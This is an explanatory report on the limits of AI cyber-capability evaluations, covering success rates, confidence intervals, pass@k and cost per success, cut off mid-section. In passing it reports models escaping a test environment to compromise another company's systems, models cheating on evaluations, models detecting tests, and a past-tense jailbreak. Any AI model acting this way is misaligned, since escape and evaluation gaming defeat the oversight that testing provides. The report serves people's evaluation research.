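# From One Successful Demonstration to a Threat at Scale: What AI Capability Evaluations Can and Cannot Show

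## What does one successful demonstration prove?

A capability evaluation tests what an artificial intelligence (AI) model can do. Some evaluations cover ordinary skills, such as writing software. Others cover tasks that could contribute to serious harm, such as breaking into computer networks, assisting work with dangerous pathogens, or swaying political opinion on a large scale. AI companies evaluate their own models, usually before release. Independent evaluators and government bodies, such as the UK's AI Security Institute, also run these tests.

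Companies have tied decisions to the results of capability evaluations. Twelve developers had published safety policies by December 2025, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) by METR, an independent evaluator. The policies it studied set capability thresholds, at which the company must strengthen its safeguards, and commit the company to testing whether its models are getting close to them. Cyberattack is a standard risk in these policies, and every member of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, names it as a key risk, according to the Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026). Regulation now requires risk assessment too, and the outcome can decide whether a company may deploy a system that cost billions of dollars, as Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues point out in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research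 Priorities* (2026).

Much of the argument over these tests depends on the inference that if a model carries out a dangerous task once in a test, it will be a threat when millions of people can use it. This inference moves from a fact about one attempt to a prediction about many people, attempts and targets.

In a similar but harmless case, an amateur basketball player, coached through an earpiece by an AI app, sinks a shot from the halfway line of an empty gym while a friend films it. The film shows that the player made the shot, but it doesn't settle whether rival teams should now worry about shots from the halfway line.

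### An existence proof under stated conditions

In April 2026 the AI Security Institute tested Claude Mythos Preview, a model that its developer, Anthropic, had released only to selected organisations. One test used "The Last Ones", a cyber range (a simulated computer network for trying out attacks safely) that imitates a company's network. An attacker needs 32 steps to get from first reconnaissance to full takeover, which the Institute estimates would take a human about 20 hours. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that the model completed the whole attack in 3 of 10 attempts and was the first model to complete it.

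Each attempt is called a run. During a run, the model works through a scaffold, the software that gives it tools, memory and repeated turns. The evaluators also choose how much effort to put into elicitation, which means drawing out the model's best performance through prompts, tools, extra training or a bigger budget. In this evaluation, the Institute allowed 100 million tokens (fragments of words, read or written) per run, and performance was still improving at that limit. It also explicitly told the model to attack and gave it network access. In the gym example, a run is one shot, the scaffold is the camera and earpiece that connect the app to the player, and elicitation is the afternoon of adjustments before recording began.

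Success under such conditions is an existence proof. It shows that the task is possible, however many later attempts fail. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, describe it as a lower bound on what the system can do. The Institute worded its finding the same way, writing that Mythos Preview is "at least capable of" attacking small, weakly defended company systems by itself once someone has got it onto the network. The range had no active defenders, and the model was not penalized for actions that would have set off alarms, so the Institute declined to say whether it could attack a well-defended system.

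For Barnett and Thiergart, one completed task conclusively establishes that a model has a capability. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) defines a capability as a regularity in a model's behaviour across many similar tasks, which no single result can establish. The disagreement is mostly about wording, but it causes problems in practice, because a headline that a model "can" take over a network is true in the first sense long before it is true in the second. Similarly, a player who has made one halfway-line shot in forty can make the shot but can't be relied on to make it. Security planners need to know whether a model can do something at all to decide what to guard against, and how reliably it can do it to decide how urgently to act.

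### What the success leaves open

At least five questions stand between a demonstration and a threat at scale.

- How often does the success recur? The player may hit one shot in three or one in three hundred. The film looks the same.
- What does it cost? An attacker pays for the failed runs as well as the one that worked.
- What must the actor still supply? Somebody had already put the player on the halfway line with a ball in hand, just as the Institute had already put Mythos Preview on the network.
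- How many actors would try? A difficult shot that ten thousand people attempt every day will go in somewhere every day.
- How do defenders respond? The gym was empty. In a game an opponent stands in the way, and after the first such basket stands closer.

The answers roughly multiply together, so a low success rate is not reassuring in itself. A model that usually fails poses little threat if each attempt is expensive and conspicuous, but it may still do a lot of damage if attempts are cheap and failure has no consequences for the attacker. Barnett and Thiergart make the related point that systems performing below human level could still enable unprecedented attacks through automation.

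Each of the five questions can be answered only for a specific threat model, a description of a path to harm that covers who acts, with what resources, by which steps and against whom. A gang that attacks thousands of small firms can succeed often enough with a success rate that would be too low for a group with one chance to attack one power station. Each path has a bottleneck, the step or resource that most limits the actor's chance of success or number of attempts. Help with any other step may change very little.

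Evaluators also need to know what the actor could have done without the model. They call this the baseline, and the improvement over it uplift. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), who want uplift to become a core measure in AI safety, define harmful uplift as the extra ability to cause harm that a model gives its user beyond what conventional tools already provide. The app has added nothing, however good the film, if the player sinks just as many shots after watching free videos.

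### Alarm and dismissal

One successful demonstration shows that the system can do the task under the conditions tested, so anyone who thought it couldn't should reconsider. Some people dismiss the result as a stunt because the conditions were artificial, which ignores this evidence. Others treat the demonstration as the threat itself, which assumes the worst answer to all five questions without checking any of them.

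Mythos Preview drew both reactions. Anthropic announced it together with a programme worth over $100 million to secure critical software. Sceptics answered that OpenAI's rival model GPT-5.5 matched it on a range of cyber benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks), and that GPT-5.5's launch had led to no catastrophe. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviewed the public evidence and reached a conclusion between the two. It estimated that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend at exploit development (turning a known flaw into a working attack), with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. Some of the sceptics had compared GPT-5.5 with an earlier, weaker version of Mythos Preview, or had used tests on which both models scored near the maximum.

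The evidence on finding flaws was less clear. Across 21 organisations, serious recorded vulnerabilities were 142% above their 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But the same programme had paid for a great deal of extra searching, so the effects of a better model and a bigger budget are hard to separate. In curl, a very heavily audited code library, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Epoch AI concluded that the model's abilities were more than hype, but left open how large the practical advance in finding flaws had been.

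A few weeks without a catastrophe after a launch may mean that the model cannot do much, as sceptics argue. It may also mean that few people tried to misuse it, that safeguards held, or that nobody has noticed the attacks yet. Those alarmed by a seven-month lead on benchmarks also infer too much, since the lead measures ability, not how many people will use it or against whom.

A model being tested can also affect real systems. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that models undergoing an internal cyber evaluation had escaped their isolated test environment and compromised systems belonging to Hugging Face, another AI company. Carter Musheno recounts the case in *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a 2026 series from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute. The incident makes it hard to argue that AI cyber skills in general work only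 in tests. But it was one event inside a leading AI company, so it doesn't show how often an outsider with ordinary resources would get the same result.

### Why a failed test proves little

If the player misses ten times, the halfway line may be out of range, or the player may have been cold, or the app may have been badly set up. Barnett and Thiergart argue that evaluators always face this doubt, because they have no principled way to tell whether they have drawn out the best a model can do. So although a success sets a lower bound on a model's capability, a failure doesn't set an upper bound.

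On a benchmark called CyberSecEval 2, GPT-4 Turbo, a model now long out of date, at first exploited 5% of the flaws in one common class. Another team then gave it a new scaffold without changing the model itself, and it exploited 71% on a single attempt and 100% when allowed several.

In a more recent case, Mythos Preview failed in April to complete the AI Security Institute's second range, "Cooling Tower", which focuses on the technology that runs industrial equipment. The Institute warned against reading much into this, since the model had got stuck on the range's ordinary IT sections. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reports that a newer version, tested in May, completed "Cooling Tower" in 3 of 10 attempts and "The Last Ones" in 6 of 10. Because this was a different version, the April model may really have lacked the ability, but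 its failure showed little about what a newer version could do about a month later.

Some models can also recognise when they are in a test and behave differently. The Singapore Consensus by Bengio and colleagues concludes that current tests cannot rule out that a model has a given harmful capability, and that the worst behaviour evaluators find is typically only a lower bound on the worst possible.

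Failures can still be informative. When the worry is human misuse, evaluators need only consider what humans could get the model to do. Suppose a team has better access than any attacker, including versions of the model without safety training and the freedom to retrain them. If that team tries hard and fails, that is a decent reason to expect weaker attackers to fail too. Barnett and Thiergart accept this in principle, provided that nobody steals the model, but doubt that current evaluations come near this standard. How much a failure shows depends mainly on the effort behind the attempt, so a reported failure with no account of the elicitation is very weak evidence.

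### The evaluation gap

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) calls this general problem the "evaluation gap", meaning that performance in tests before release does not reliably predict usefulness or risk in the real world. The report gives three reasons. First, many benchmarks do not measure what they are meant to measure. A multiple-choice format, for example, can let a model reach the right answer by a shortcut. Second, even a sound score may not carry over to real use. In one study, models that researchers had tuned to sound warm made errors 10 to 30 percentage points more often than the original models, while scoring about the same on benchmarks. Third, testers cannot foresee every use. For example, researchers got past safety training by putting harmful requests in the past tense.

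The report covers evidence published before December 2025, and models have improved a great deal since. But the Singapore Consensus, dated July 2026, still describes a consistent gap between what benchmarks suggest AI agents can do and what they do reliably in practice.

The gap between a model's test score and its real-world performance can run in either direction, so subtracting a fixed amount from every score won't correct for it. The *International AI Safety Report* stresses that tests often overstate practical usefulness, while the Singapore Consensus stresses that they understate worst-case risk. Both can be true of the same model, because a typical user with a messy problem and no expert scaffold gets less out of it than the score suggests, while the most skilled and persistent user gets more. An estimate of harm at scale has to account for both kinds of user, and a single test result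 doesn't show how either would fare.

### Distance to harm

If a model's effect depends on who uses it, an evaluation has to specify the user. CSIS describes this dependence in terms of gates and ladders. A gate is the point at which a particular harmful outcome becomes feasible for a particular actor, and its height represents how hard that point is to reach, not how bad the outcome would be. The ladder is made up of the actor's expertise, money, materials, access, staff and audience. Every actor starts with some rungs, though a state has most of them and a novice only one or two. AI adds some of the missing rungs but not others. It can write propaganda but not supply an audience that trusts the source, and it can explain uranium enrichment but not supply a centrifuge.

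On this account, an impressive skill counts as a dangerous capability only if it eases a real constraint on an actor following a plausible path to harm. The danger is significant if more actors can then cause that harm, or can cause it much faster, more reliably, on a larger scale or with better concealment.

Musheno's example is a 2026 study in which researchers used AI to design genomes for bacteriophages, viruses that infect bacteria. They tested nearly 300 designs, and 16 worked. This is a striking demonstration, but it relied on expertise, specially adapted models, DNA synthesis and extensive laboratory screening, a combination few people have. A well-equipped laboratory might use the new capability, but a novice could not.

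The ladder picture is good for showing why "the model did it" does not imply "anyone can do it". But it has no units, so nobody can say how far one rung takes an actor. It also shows only one actor's ladder, not how many others are just short of the same gate. For harm at scale, that number may matter more than the height of the gate. Helping ten thousand people over a low gate can do more harm than saving a state some time on work it would have finished anyway.

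### What kind of assessment a demonstration belongs to

The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (April 2025) describes three ways developers get from test results to a judgement about risk, and a single success counts differently in each.

In a relative capability assessment, evaluators compare a new model with one they have already judged. If the new model scores consistently lower on biology benchmarks than a model the developer considered safe to release, the developer can treat it as safe too. This method is quick and works well for models behind the leading edge, but it stops working once a model is better than every earlier one. A single striking success has little effect on the result, because evaluators compare whole sets of scores.

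A bottleneck assessment tests whether a model removes a specific obstacle that experts believe is holding attackers back. Success at the task suggests that the model may remove the obstacle. Failure is also informative if evaluators tried hard to draw out the model's best performance. If the obstacle would remain however many people had the model, evaluators can say something about scale without guessing how many would try an attack. All of this depends on having picked the right obstacle, and the Frontier Model Forum concedes that experts may pick the wrong one. It also concedes that an attacker might get past the obstacle by combining two models that each fail alone.

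When developers can no longer identify a bottleneck, they can run a threat simulation, in which people attempt a safe imitation of a large part of the path to harm, some with the model and some without. This is the most direct of the three measures. But it gives participants things that a real attacker would have to find alone, such as a clearly defined goal, a laboratory and materials. A null result also needs careful interpretation, because random variation can hide a real effect in a small trial.

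## How reliable is a model that has succeeded once?

Claude Mythos Preview completed "The Last Ones" in three of ten runs. Whether an attacker could rely on the model depends on its success rate over many more runs, which we can estimate only roughly from ten, and on how many failures the attacker can tolerate.

### Thirty-two steps

The AI Security Institute (AISI) built a network of about 20 machines on four subnetworks for "The Last Ones", according to its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. AISI counts a run as complete only if the model finishes all 32 steps, but it also records how far the model gets in each run. Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps. The next best model, Anthropic's older Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16 and never completed a run.

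Those averages don't show how much the runs varied. Mythos Preview's three completed runs account for 96 of its roughly 220 steps, which leaves an average of about 18 for each of the seven that failed. Its failed runs got barely further on average than Opus 4.6's runs did, so the difference between the two models came mostly from the runs Mythos Preview completed.

The steps also differ in how much work they take. In *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, an earlier AISI study of seven models, the best single run reached step 22. The study equates that with about 6 of the estimated 14 hours a human expert would need for the full attack. The last ten steps would then take the expert about 8 hours, nearly three times as long per step as the first 22. An average of 22 steps is therefore about two-thirds of the attack's steps but less than half of the work in expert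 hours.

AISI has since raised the total for the full attack from 14 human hours to about 20. Its April report on Mythos Preview and its July comparison of open-weight models both give the higher figure, and neither explains the change. AISI presents all of these figures as estimates, so a headline about a "20-hour attack" could be off by several hours. This uncertainty doesn't affect the count of completed runs.

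Even a small chance of failure at each step adds up over 32 steps. If every step were equally hard and succeeded or failed independently, a model would need to succeed at about 96% of steps to have a 30% chance of finishing all 32, and at about 98% to have a 60% chance. Under the same assumptions, a model that finishes 30% of its runs would average about 18 steps, but Mythos Preview averaged 22. That fits the human estimate that the late steps are harder, although ten runs are too few to be sure.

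### What ten runs can pin down

A model that succeeds in three of ten runs has an estimated success rate of 30%, but its true rate could plausibly be 15% or 50%. A model with a true rate of 15% would succeed three or more times in ten runs about 18% of the time, and a model with a true rate of 50% would succeed three or fewer times about 17% of the time.

A confidence interval measures this uncertainty. For 3 successes in 10 attempts, the exact 95% interval runs from about 7% to 65%. At the lower rate, a model would have a 1-in-40 chance of succeeding three or more times in ten, and at the upper rate it would have the same chance of succeeding three or fewer times. April's result is therefore consistent with a model that finishes the attack about once in fifteen tries or one that finishes it about two times in three.

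The newer version of Mythos Preview succeeded in 6 of 10 runs in May, which gives an interval of about 26% to 88% that overlaps heavily with April's. If the two versions were equally good, chance would split their nine successes in twenty runs six to three, or more unevenly, about 37% of the time. The two counts alone therefore don't show that the newer version was better. The stronger evidence is that it also completed "Cooling Tower", which the April version could not. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that GPT-5.5 finished "The Last Ones" in 3 of 10 runs. The April version of Mythos Preview had the same count, but that doesn't show the two models were equally reliable.

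Even when a model fails or succeeds in every run, a small number of runs leaves its true success rate uncertain. Ten failures in ten runs are compatible with a rate as high as 31%, and ten successes with one as low as 69%. Several older models had only five runs on the range at the full token budget, and five failures in five are compatible with a rate of up to 52%. Step counts add information that pass-or-fail statistics leave out, because a model that always gets stuck early is clearly not close to finishing half its runs.

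Halving the width of the interval takes about four times as many runs. Thirty successes in 100 runs would give an interval of about 21% to 40%. Evaluators often run every task the same number of times, even after the result has become clear. Because long runs cost money, *Knowing When to Stop*, by Pilditch, proposes continuing only with tasks whose success rates remain uncertain. In an evaluation with 200 tasks and ten planned runs of each, this method cut between 57% and 97% of the planned runs, depending on the setting, and led to equivalent overall conclusions. The paper reports that the method is more cautious with weak models, because rare successes matter most there. Evaluators looking for the first sign of a dangerous ability are often in that position, so they should probably expect to cut fewer runs.

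Recorded successes also need checking before anyone counts them, because the model may have cheated. Every model in AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* tried prohibited shortcuts in some cyber tests. These attempts occurred in 7.8% to 14.1% of runs, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, found past tests in which shortcuts had worked. AISI has people read the transcripts behind all the capability results it publishes. With only ten runs, one wrongly counted success matters, since removing one of three successes would leave 2 of 10, with an interval of about 3% to 56%.

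### One success, or success every time

Researchers use three measures to describe how a model performs over several attempts, based on p, the chance that a single run succeeds.

pass@1 = p

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

pass^k = p^k

pass@1 is the chance of success in one run. pass@k is the chance of at least one success in k runs. All k runs fail with probability (1 − p)^k, and any other outcome includes a success. pass^k is the chance that all k runs succeed. The table works these out for success rates of 30% and 60%, the shares that the two versions of Mythos Preview finished.

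| Runs (k) | pass@k at 30% | pass^k at 30% | pass@k at 60% | pass^k at 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% | 60% | 60% |
| 2 | 51% | 9% | 84% | 36% |
| 5 | 83% | 0.2% | 99% | 8% |
| 10 | 97% | 0.0006% | 99.99% | 0.6% |

A model that succeeds 30% of the time is likely to succeed at least once in five runs but almost certain not to succeed in all five. Doubling its success rate raises the chance of at least one success (pass@5) by 16 percentage points and multiplies the chance of five successes (pass^5) by 32. The same improvement can therefore matter much more to an attacker who needs five successes in a row than to one who needs a single success.

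Uncertainty about p makes both measures uncertain. Three successes in ten attempts are consistent with values of p from 7% to 65%, so pass@5 could be from about 30% to more than 99%, and pass^5 from practically zero to about 12%.

The amateur player from the gym needs only one basket for the film, however many shots miss, so pass@k is the right measure. It also suits an attacker who loses little by failing and can easily recognise success, such as a criminal who tries a great many poorly protected firms. pass^k suits someone who needs several successes with no failure in between, perhaps because one failure would expose the whole operation. Someone who has only enough scarce material for one attempt has a pass@1 chance of success, which is 30% rather than the 83% in the table.

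Many cases lie in between, with only some failures exposing the attacker. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability p, and each failure exposes the attacker and ends the campaign with probability d. An attacker who keeps trying until success or exposure then eventually succeeds with probability p / (p + (1 − p)d). With p at 30%, that probability is 81% if one failure in ten exposes the attacker, 46% if half do, and 30% if all do. The same model can therefore be a much more serious threat to targets that rarely notice failed attempts than to targets that usually do.

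Repeated attempts help only if success is recognisable. A person who asks a model the same hard question ten times may receive one correct answer and not know which it is. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), an AISI study, tested something close to this by letting models submit answers repeatedly within a run. In one condition the model was told whether each answer was right, and in the other it was told only that the answer had been received. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions from many fields, repeated answers raised the score by 25.2 percentage points with feedback and by 9.3 without. Feedback made a smaller but significant difference on SWE-Bench Pro, a software benchmark, and no significant difference to eventual success on the other three benchmarks in that comparison.

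McFadyen and colleagues normally gave a model credit if any of its answers in a run was correct. When they scored only the first or only the last answer in the runs without feedback, success rates fell on most benchmarks. The drop was largest on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations, where models often gave a good answer and then a worse one. A user with no answer key might well have kept the worse answer. An intruder, by contrast, usually knows when a break-in has worked, and in AISI's cyber tests the evaluators told the model when it had succeeded. So pass@k is a more realistic measure for break-ins than for tasks whose results are hard to judge.

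### Why repeated attempts may not add up

Both formulas hold only if every attempt has the same chance of success and the outcome of one attempt gives no information about the next. Neither condition is safe to assume, partly because tasks differ in difficulty. The same average success rate can come from very different success rates on individual tasks.

| How a 30% average comes about | At least one success in five runs of a task | Five successes in five |
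|---|---|---|
| The model solves every task 30% of the time | 83% | 0.2% |
| It solves half the tasks 50% of the time and the other half 10% | 69% | 1.6% |
| It always solves 30% of the tasks and never solves the rest | 30% | 30% |

These figures are averages over the tasks. In the bottom row, the model either always succeeds at a task or always fails, so an attacker who fails once gains nothing by trying again. Whenever tasks differ in difficulty, putting the average success rate into the formulas makes pass@k too high and pass^k too low.

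An average success rate doesn't show how reliably a model can repeat a success on a given task. Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on AISI's expert-level "capture-the-flag" tasks, self-contained exercises in which the model has to break into a system to find a hidden string. If it had a 73% chance on every task, it would succeed five times in a row on a given task about 21% of the time. If it always solved 73% of the tasks and never solved the others, the average chance of five successes in a row would be 73%. The true figure is probably in between, and only results for each task can show where. On the six longest tasks in AISI's time-horizon tests, which AISI estimates would take an expert more than eight hours each, Mythos Preview succeeded in every run, and GPT-5.5 did so on five of the six. These models are therefore close to certain to succeed on some tasks, and an overall average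 combines those tasks with others where they are less reliable.

Results can also vary widely between attempts at the same task, as *AgentCyberRange* (2026) found when it tested AI systems on several realistic simulated networks. The systems completed a fair share of the attack tasks but had trouble with long chains of steps after the initial break-in. A system that fails on such a network may well succeed on another attempt.

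"The Last Ones" raises the opposite problem, because all ten runs attacked the same network. The interval of 7% to 65% accounts for chance differences between runs on that network, but not for differences between networks. On another company's network, the same model might finish nearly every time or never. Even a hundred more runs on the original network would provide very little evidence of how the model would perform on a different one.

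Outside a test, attempts may depend on one another for other reasons. If a model consistently misses a weakness, thousands of people using that model may all miss it too. An attacker can learn from a failed attempt and do better on the next, which makes pass@k too low, but defenders can also learn from it, which makes pass@k too high. The size of each effect depends on the target, so nobody can work out the success rate of a real campaign from p alone.

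### Whether reliability has kept up with ability

The most detailed study of how reliably AI agents (models that act through tools) behave is *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026), from Princeton University. It takes its idea of reliability from aviation, nuclear power and other fields where failures can be disastrous, and divides it into four dimensions. Consistency means getting the same result when nothing has changed. Robustness means coping with reworded instructions, faulty tools or altered data formats. Predictability is whether a model's stated confidence matches its actual results. Safety is defined narrowly, as how much damage the model does when it breaks the rules of its task.

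Their measure of outcome consistency is

C = (1/T) × Σ (2p_t − 1)²

where T is the number of tasks, p_t is the share of runs of task t that succeeded, and the sum runs over all the tasks. A task that the model always solves scores 1, and so does a task that it always fails. A task that it solves half the time scores 0. With only a few runs per task the measure comes out too high. Over five runs, a task with a true success rate of 50% scores 0.2 on average instead of 0.

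This formula is useful to a company that wants to know whether its software will behave tomorrow as it did today, but it can give a more dangerous model a lower score. A model that never succeeds gets a perfect score. On "The Last Ones", the April version finished 30% of attacks and has a consistency of 0.16, while the May version finished 60% and has a consistency of only 0.04.

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, and ran each task in two benchmarks five times. GAIA has 165 tasks for a general assistant, such as looking things up on the web and working with files. τ-bench simulates customer service for an airline, and the study used only 26 of its 50 tasks because the other 24 contained errors. Where they could, the researchers turned off the deliberate randomness in how a model picks its words, so the models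 might be less consistent in ordinary use than in the study. Much of the remaining variation came from small effects such as server load and hardware rounding.

Over 24 months of model releases, reliability rose much less than accuracy. The overall reliability score, which averages consistency, robustness and predictability, improved moderately on τ-bench and barely at all on GAIA. Outcome consistency stayed low, and agents that could solve a task often failed when they tried it again. Newer models did, however, estimate their chances of success more accurately and break fewer rules. Most handled faulty tools well, but many still performed worse when someone rephrased the instructions.

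Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models have more ways to approach a task and so vary more from run to run. The consistency formula may also explain some of this, since it counts a weak model that fails every time as perfectly consistent.

None of these tasks is dangerous, and an attack has a different standard of success. An airline's agent has to get every customer's refund right, while an attacker may need to succeed only once. Rabanser and colleagues point out that people can use unreliable coding assistants because someone checks the output before it takes effect. A skilled attacker who supervises a model can make up for its failures in the same way. The Princeton results are therefore a good reason to doubt that a model can reliably carry out a long operation unattended, but a weaker reason to think it is harmless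 when someone patient is using it.

On cyber tasks, McFadyen and colleagues found clearer progress. They separated which tasks a model can solve at all, which they call its reach, from how often it solves them. To rule out lucky successes, they counted a task as within reach only if the model solved it in at least two of five runs. This rule is sensible for measuring reliability but poor for early warning, because a task the model solves 30% of the time would pass only 47% of the time, and one it solves 10% of the time would pass only 8% of the time. On 71 capture-the-flag tasks, newer models had more tasks within reach and solved those tasks more consistently, with the biggest gains on the hardest ones. Reliability also improved on four of the five other benchmarks in this analysis, all except HealthBench.

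The disagreement with the Princeton study comes partly from how each group measures reliability. If a model's success rate on a task rises from 30% to 50%, McFadyen and colleagues count that as better reliability, while the Princeton measure of outcome consistency falls from 0.16 to 0. McFadyen and colleagues also gave their models far larger token budgets than usual and let them correct themselves within a run. Success rate is the more relevant measure for estimating how often a model will succeed at a dangerous task.

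According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (1 December 2026), both OpenAI models solved "Zero Energy", AISI's hardest range, in every completed run, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never solved it. The range has stronger security controls than "The Last Ones", and its builders did not plant a way in. AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the results show what the models can do without them, not what an ordinary customer would get. When a model solves a range every time, pass@k and pass^k are equal, and the number of failures an attacker can tolerate no longer matters much.

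## How much does a success cost?

A model costs money to use even if it solves a task in every run, and the spending limit for each run affects how often a model succeeds.

### No success rate without a budget

Every test limits how long the model can work. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) describes one benchmark with a limit of 300 turns (rounds of acting and seeing the result) and another with a limit of two hours. Within two hours, Mythos Preview succeeded in the intended way on 157 of 898 tasks, or about 17%. It would presumably have solved fewer in ten minutes and more in a week, so the 17% depends on the time limit as well as the model.

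Extra budget used to make little difference, because models lost track of long tasks and seldom recovered from mistakes. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, a joint study with the security company Irregular from March 2026, found that newer models made good use of budgets 10 to 50 times larger than evaluators normally allow. Each organisation tested models released before and during November 2025 on some of its own private cyber tasks. AISI allowed 50 million tokens per run and Irregular 1,000 turns. Both used software that condenses a model's earlier work so that a run can continue after the model's working memory fills up.

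In AISI's tests, the success rate rose roughly with the logarithm of the tokens used, so each doubling of the budget added about the same number of percentage points. Going from 25 to 50 million tokens therefore raised the success rate about as much as going from 1 to 2 million, but took 25 times as many additional tokens. The models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 to 50 million tokens. An evaluator who stopped at 10 million would have recorded those tasks as beyond the models' ability.

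These long runs were still cheap. AISI's runs cost about $10 on average and always less than $60. Irregular's runs averaged under $1 on easier tasks and up to $20 on most hard ones, with a few hard tasks approaching $100.

The study covers only cyber tasks. Its samples were large enough to show that bigger budgets help but too small to estimate the success rates precisely, so the curves could shift with more data. The results also don't show exactly how much of the gain came from the models and how much from the scaffold.

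### Bigger budgets outside cyber

McFadyen and colleagues tested the same idea in other fields by raising each benchmark's budget from the top of its usual range to a much higher cap. The increases differ greatly in size, so the last column shows the gain per doubling of the budget.

| Benchmark | Tokens per run | Average gain (points) | Gain per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Pro (software) | 16 million to 30 million | 0.3 | 0.3 |
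| TerminalBench (command-line work) | 7.3 million to 10 million | 1.3 | 2.8 |
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 1 million to 10 million | 11.7 | 3.5 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 to 5 million | 11.9 | 1.9 |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 to 10 million | 0.3 | 0.03 |

TerminalBench gained nearly as much per doubling of the budget as FrontierMath, though the FrontierMath figure rests on only 12 problems. TerminalBench looks unresponsive at first because its usual budget was already close to the cap. HealthBench is the clear exception, since it gained almost nothing from a budget more than 600 times larger.

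AISI's *More compute, more capability* suggests that extra tokens help most where a model can check its own work, for example by running code, and help little where feedback is weak. That would explain the HealthBench result, and it fits Humanity's Last Exam, where the gain was 15.5 points with feedback on whether the model's answers were right and 8.3 points without it. None of these benchmarks involves laboratory work or persuasion, so there is no good reason to assume that the logarithmic pattern holds for those tasks.

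Even within cyber security, spending more doesn't always raise the success rate much. In *Beyond Success Rate*, Kassianik, Nelson and Singer (2026) gave models both attack exercises and defensive ones, in which the models investigated an intrusion from a company's logs. On the defensive exercises, doubling one model's spending cap from $2.10 to $4.20 raised its score from 73.0% to 73.9%.

### Turning a success rate into a price

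Irregular's *When Success Rates Mislead* proposes reporting a cost per success, which is the total cost of all runs divided by the number that succeeded. If a run costs c and succeeds with probability p, an attacker needs 1/p runs on average, so

cost per success = c / p

Erol, El and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-of-Pass*, had already defined the same ratio for language models in general.

If each run costs $10, a success costs about $33 on average at a 30% success rate and $200 at a 5% rate. A criminal with a few hundred dollars could afford either, even though a model that scores 30% on a test looks promising and one that scores 5% looks poor.

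An attacker may have to spend more than the average cost to get one success. With a 5% success rate, there is a 36% chance that the first 20 runs, costing $200, all fail. The attacker would have to budget for 45 runs, or $450, to have a 90% chance of at least one success (this is pass@k expressed in dollars). With a 30% rate, seven runs and $70 are enough. The success rate itself is also uncertain when it is estimated from a small sample. Three successes in ten runs are compatible with rates from 7% to 65%, so at $10 a run the true cost per success could be from about $15 to $150.

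Irregular gives two results from its own tests of a leading model. On one task, the model succeeded in 1.7% of runs at $3.81 per run, or $224 per success. On the other, it succeeded in 4.16% of runs at $40.18 per run, or $965 per success. Successful runs on the second task cost only $7.15 on average, because a run ends when the model succeeds, while a failing run often continues to the limit. Quoting only the cost of a successful run would therefore understate the cost per success by a factor of 135.

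Irregular concludes that evaluators should treat such tasks as practically solved. That goes too far if the rate comes from very few successes. One success in 24 runs would produce the 4.16% rate, and in that case the 95% interval for the cost per success would run from about $190 to $38,000.

The formula doesn't work when there are no successes. In that case, Irregular recommends stating how much the evaluators spent before they stopped, since a task still unsolved after $10,000 is very different from one abandoned after $2.

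### Why the cost falls and then rises

With a very small budget, nearly every run ends before the model makes much progress, so the few successes are expensive. A larger budget lets more runs finish, and the cost per success falls. Beyond some point, the extra money goes mostly to runs that will fail because the model has made a fatal mistake or met a problem it can't solve, and the cost per success rises again. AISI and Irregular both found this pattern on their difficult tasks.

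The logarithmic pattern leads to the same shape. AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and might reach 30% with 50 million. The table fills in the values between, on the simplifying assumption that every run uses its whole budget.

| Tokens per run | Success rate | Tokens per success |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 million | 2.8% | 54 million |
| 3 million | 8.1% | 37 million |
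| 10 million | 17.5% | 57 million |
| 50 million | 30% | 167 million |

The cost per success is lowest with a budget of about 3 million tokens, at which the model still fails more than nine times in ten. The actual rise in cost at larger budgets would be gentler, because real runs stop when they succeed. Still, the budget with the lowest cost per success can be far from the budget that shows the most a model can do.

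Kassianik and colleagues ran DeepSeek v4 Flash, an inexpensive model whose weights anyone can download, three times on each of 39 attack exercises. Raising the spending cap from $0.80 to $2.10 per run increased the success rate from 76.1% to 86.4% and the reported cost per solved exercise from $1.03 to $1.45. The reported costs appear to be the total for all three rounds divided by the number of exercises solved in an average round. Dividing by all successful runs instead gives about $0.34 and $0.48, which is still an increase of about 40%. The higher cap produced roughly 12 more successes for an additional $18.45, or about $1.50 each, more than four times the average cost of a success under the lower cap.

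Comparing two models by cost per success makes sense only on tasks that both can do and will attempt. In the same study, GPT-5.6 Sol had the lowest cost per solved exercise of any model, $0.42, but it solved only 9% of the exercises. Its cost was so low because it refused 106 of its 117 runs, and a refusal costs almost nothing.

### Cheaper than a person?

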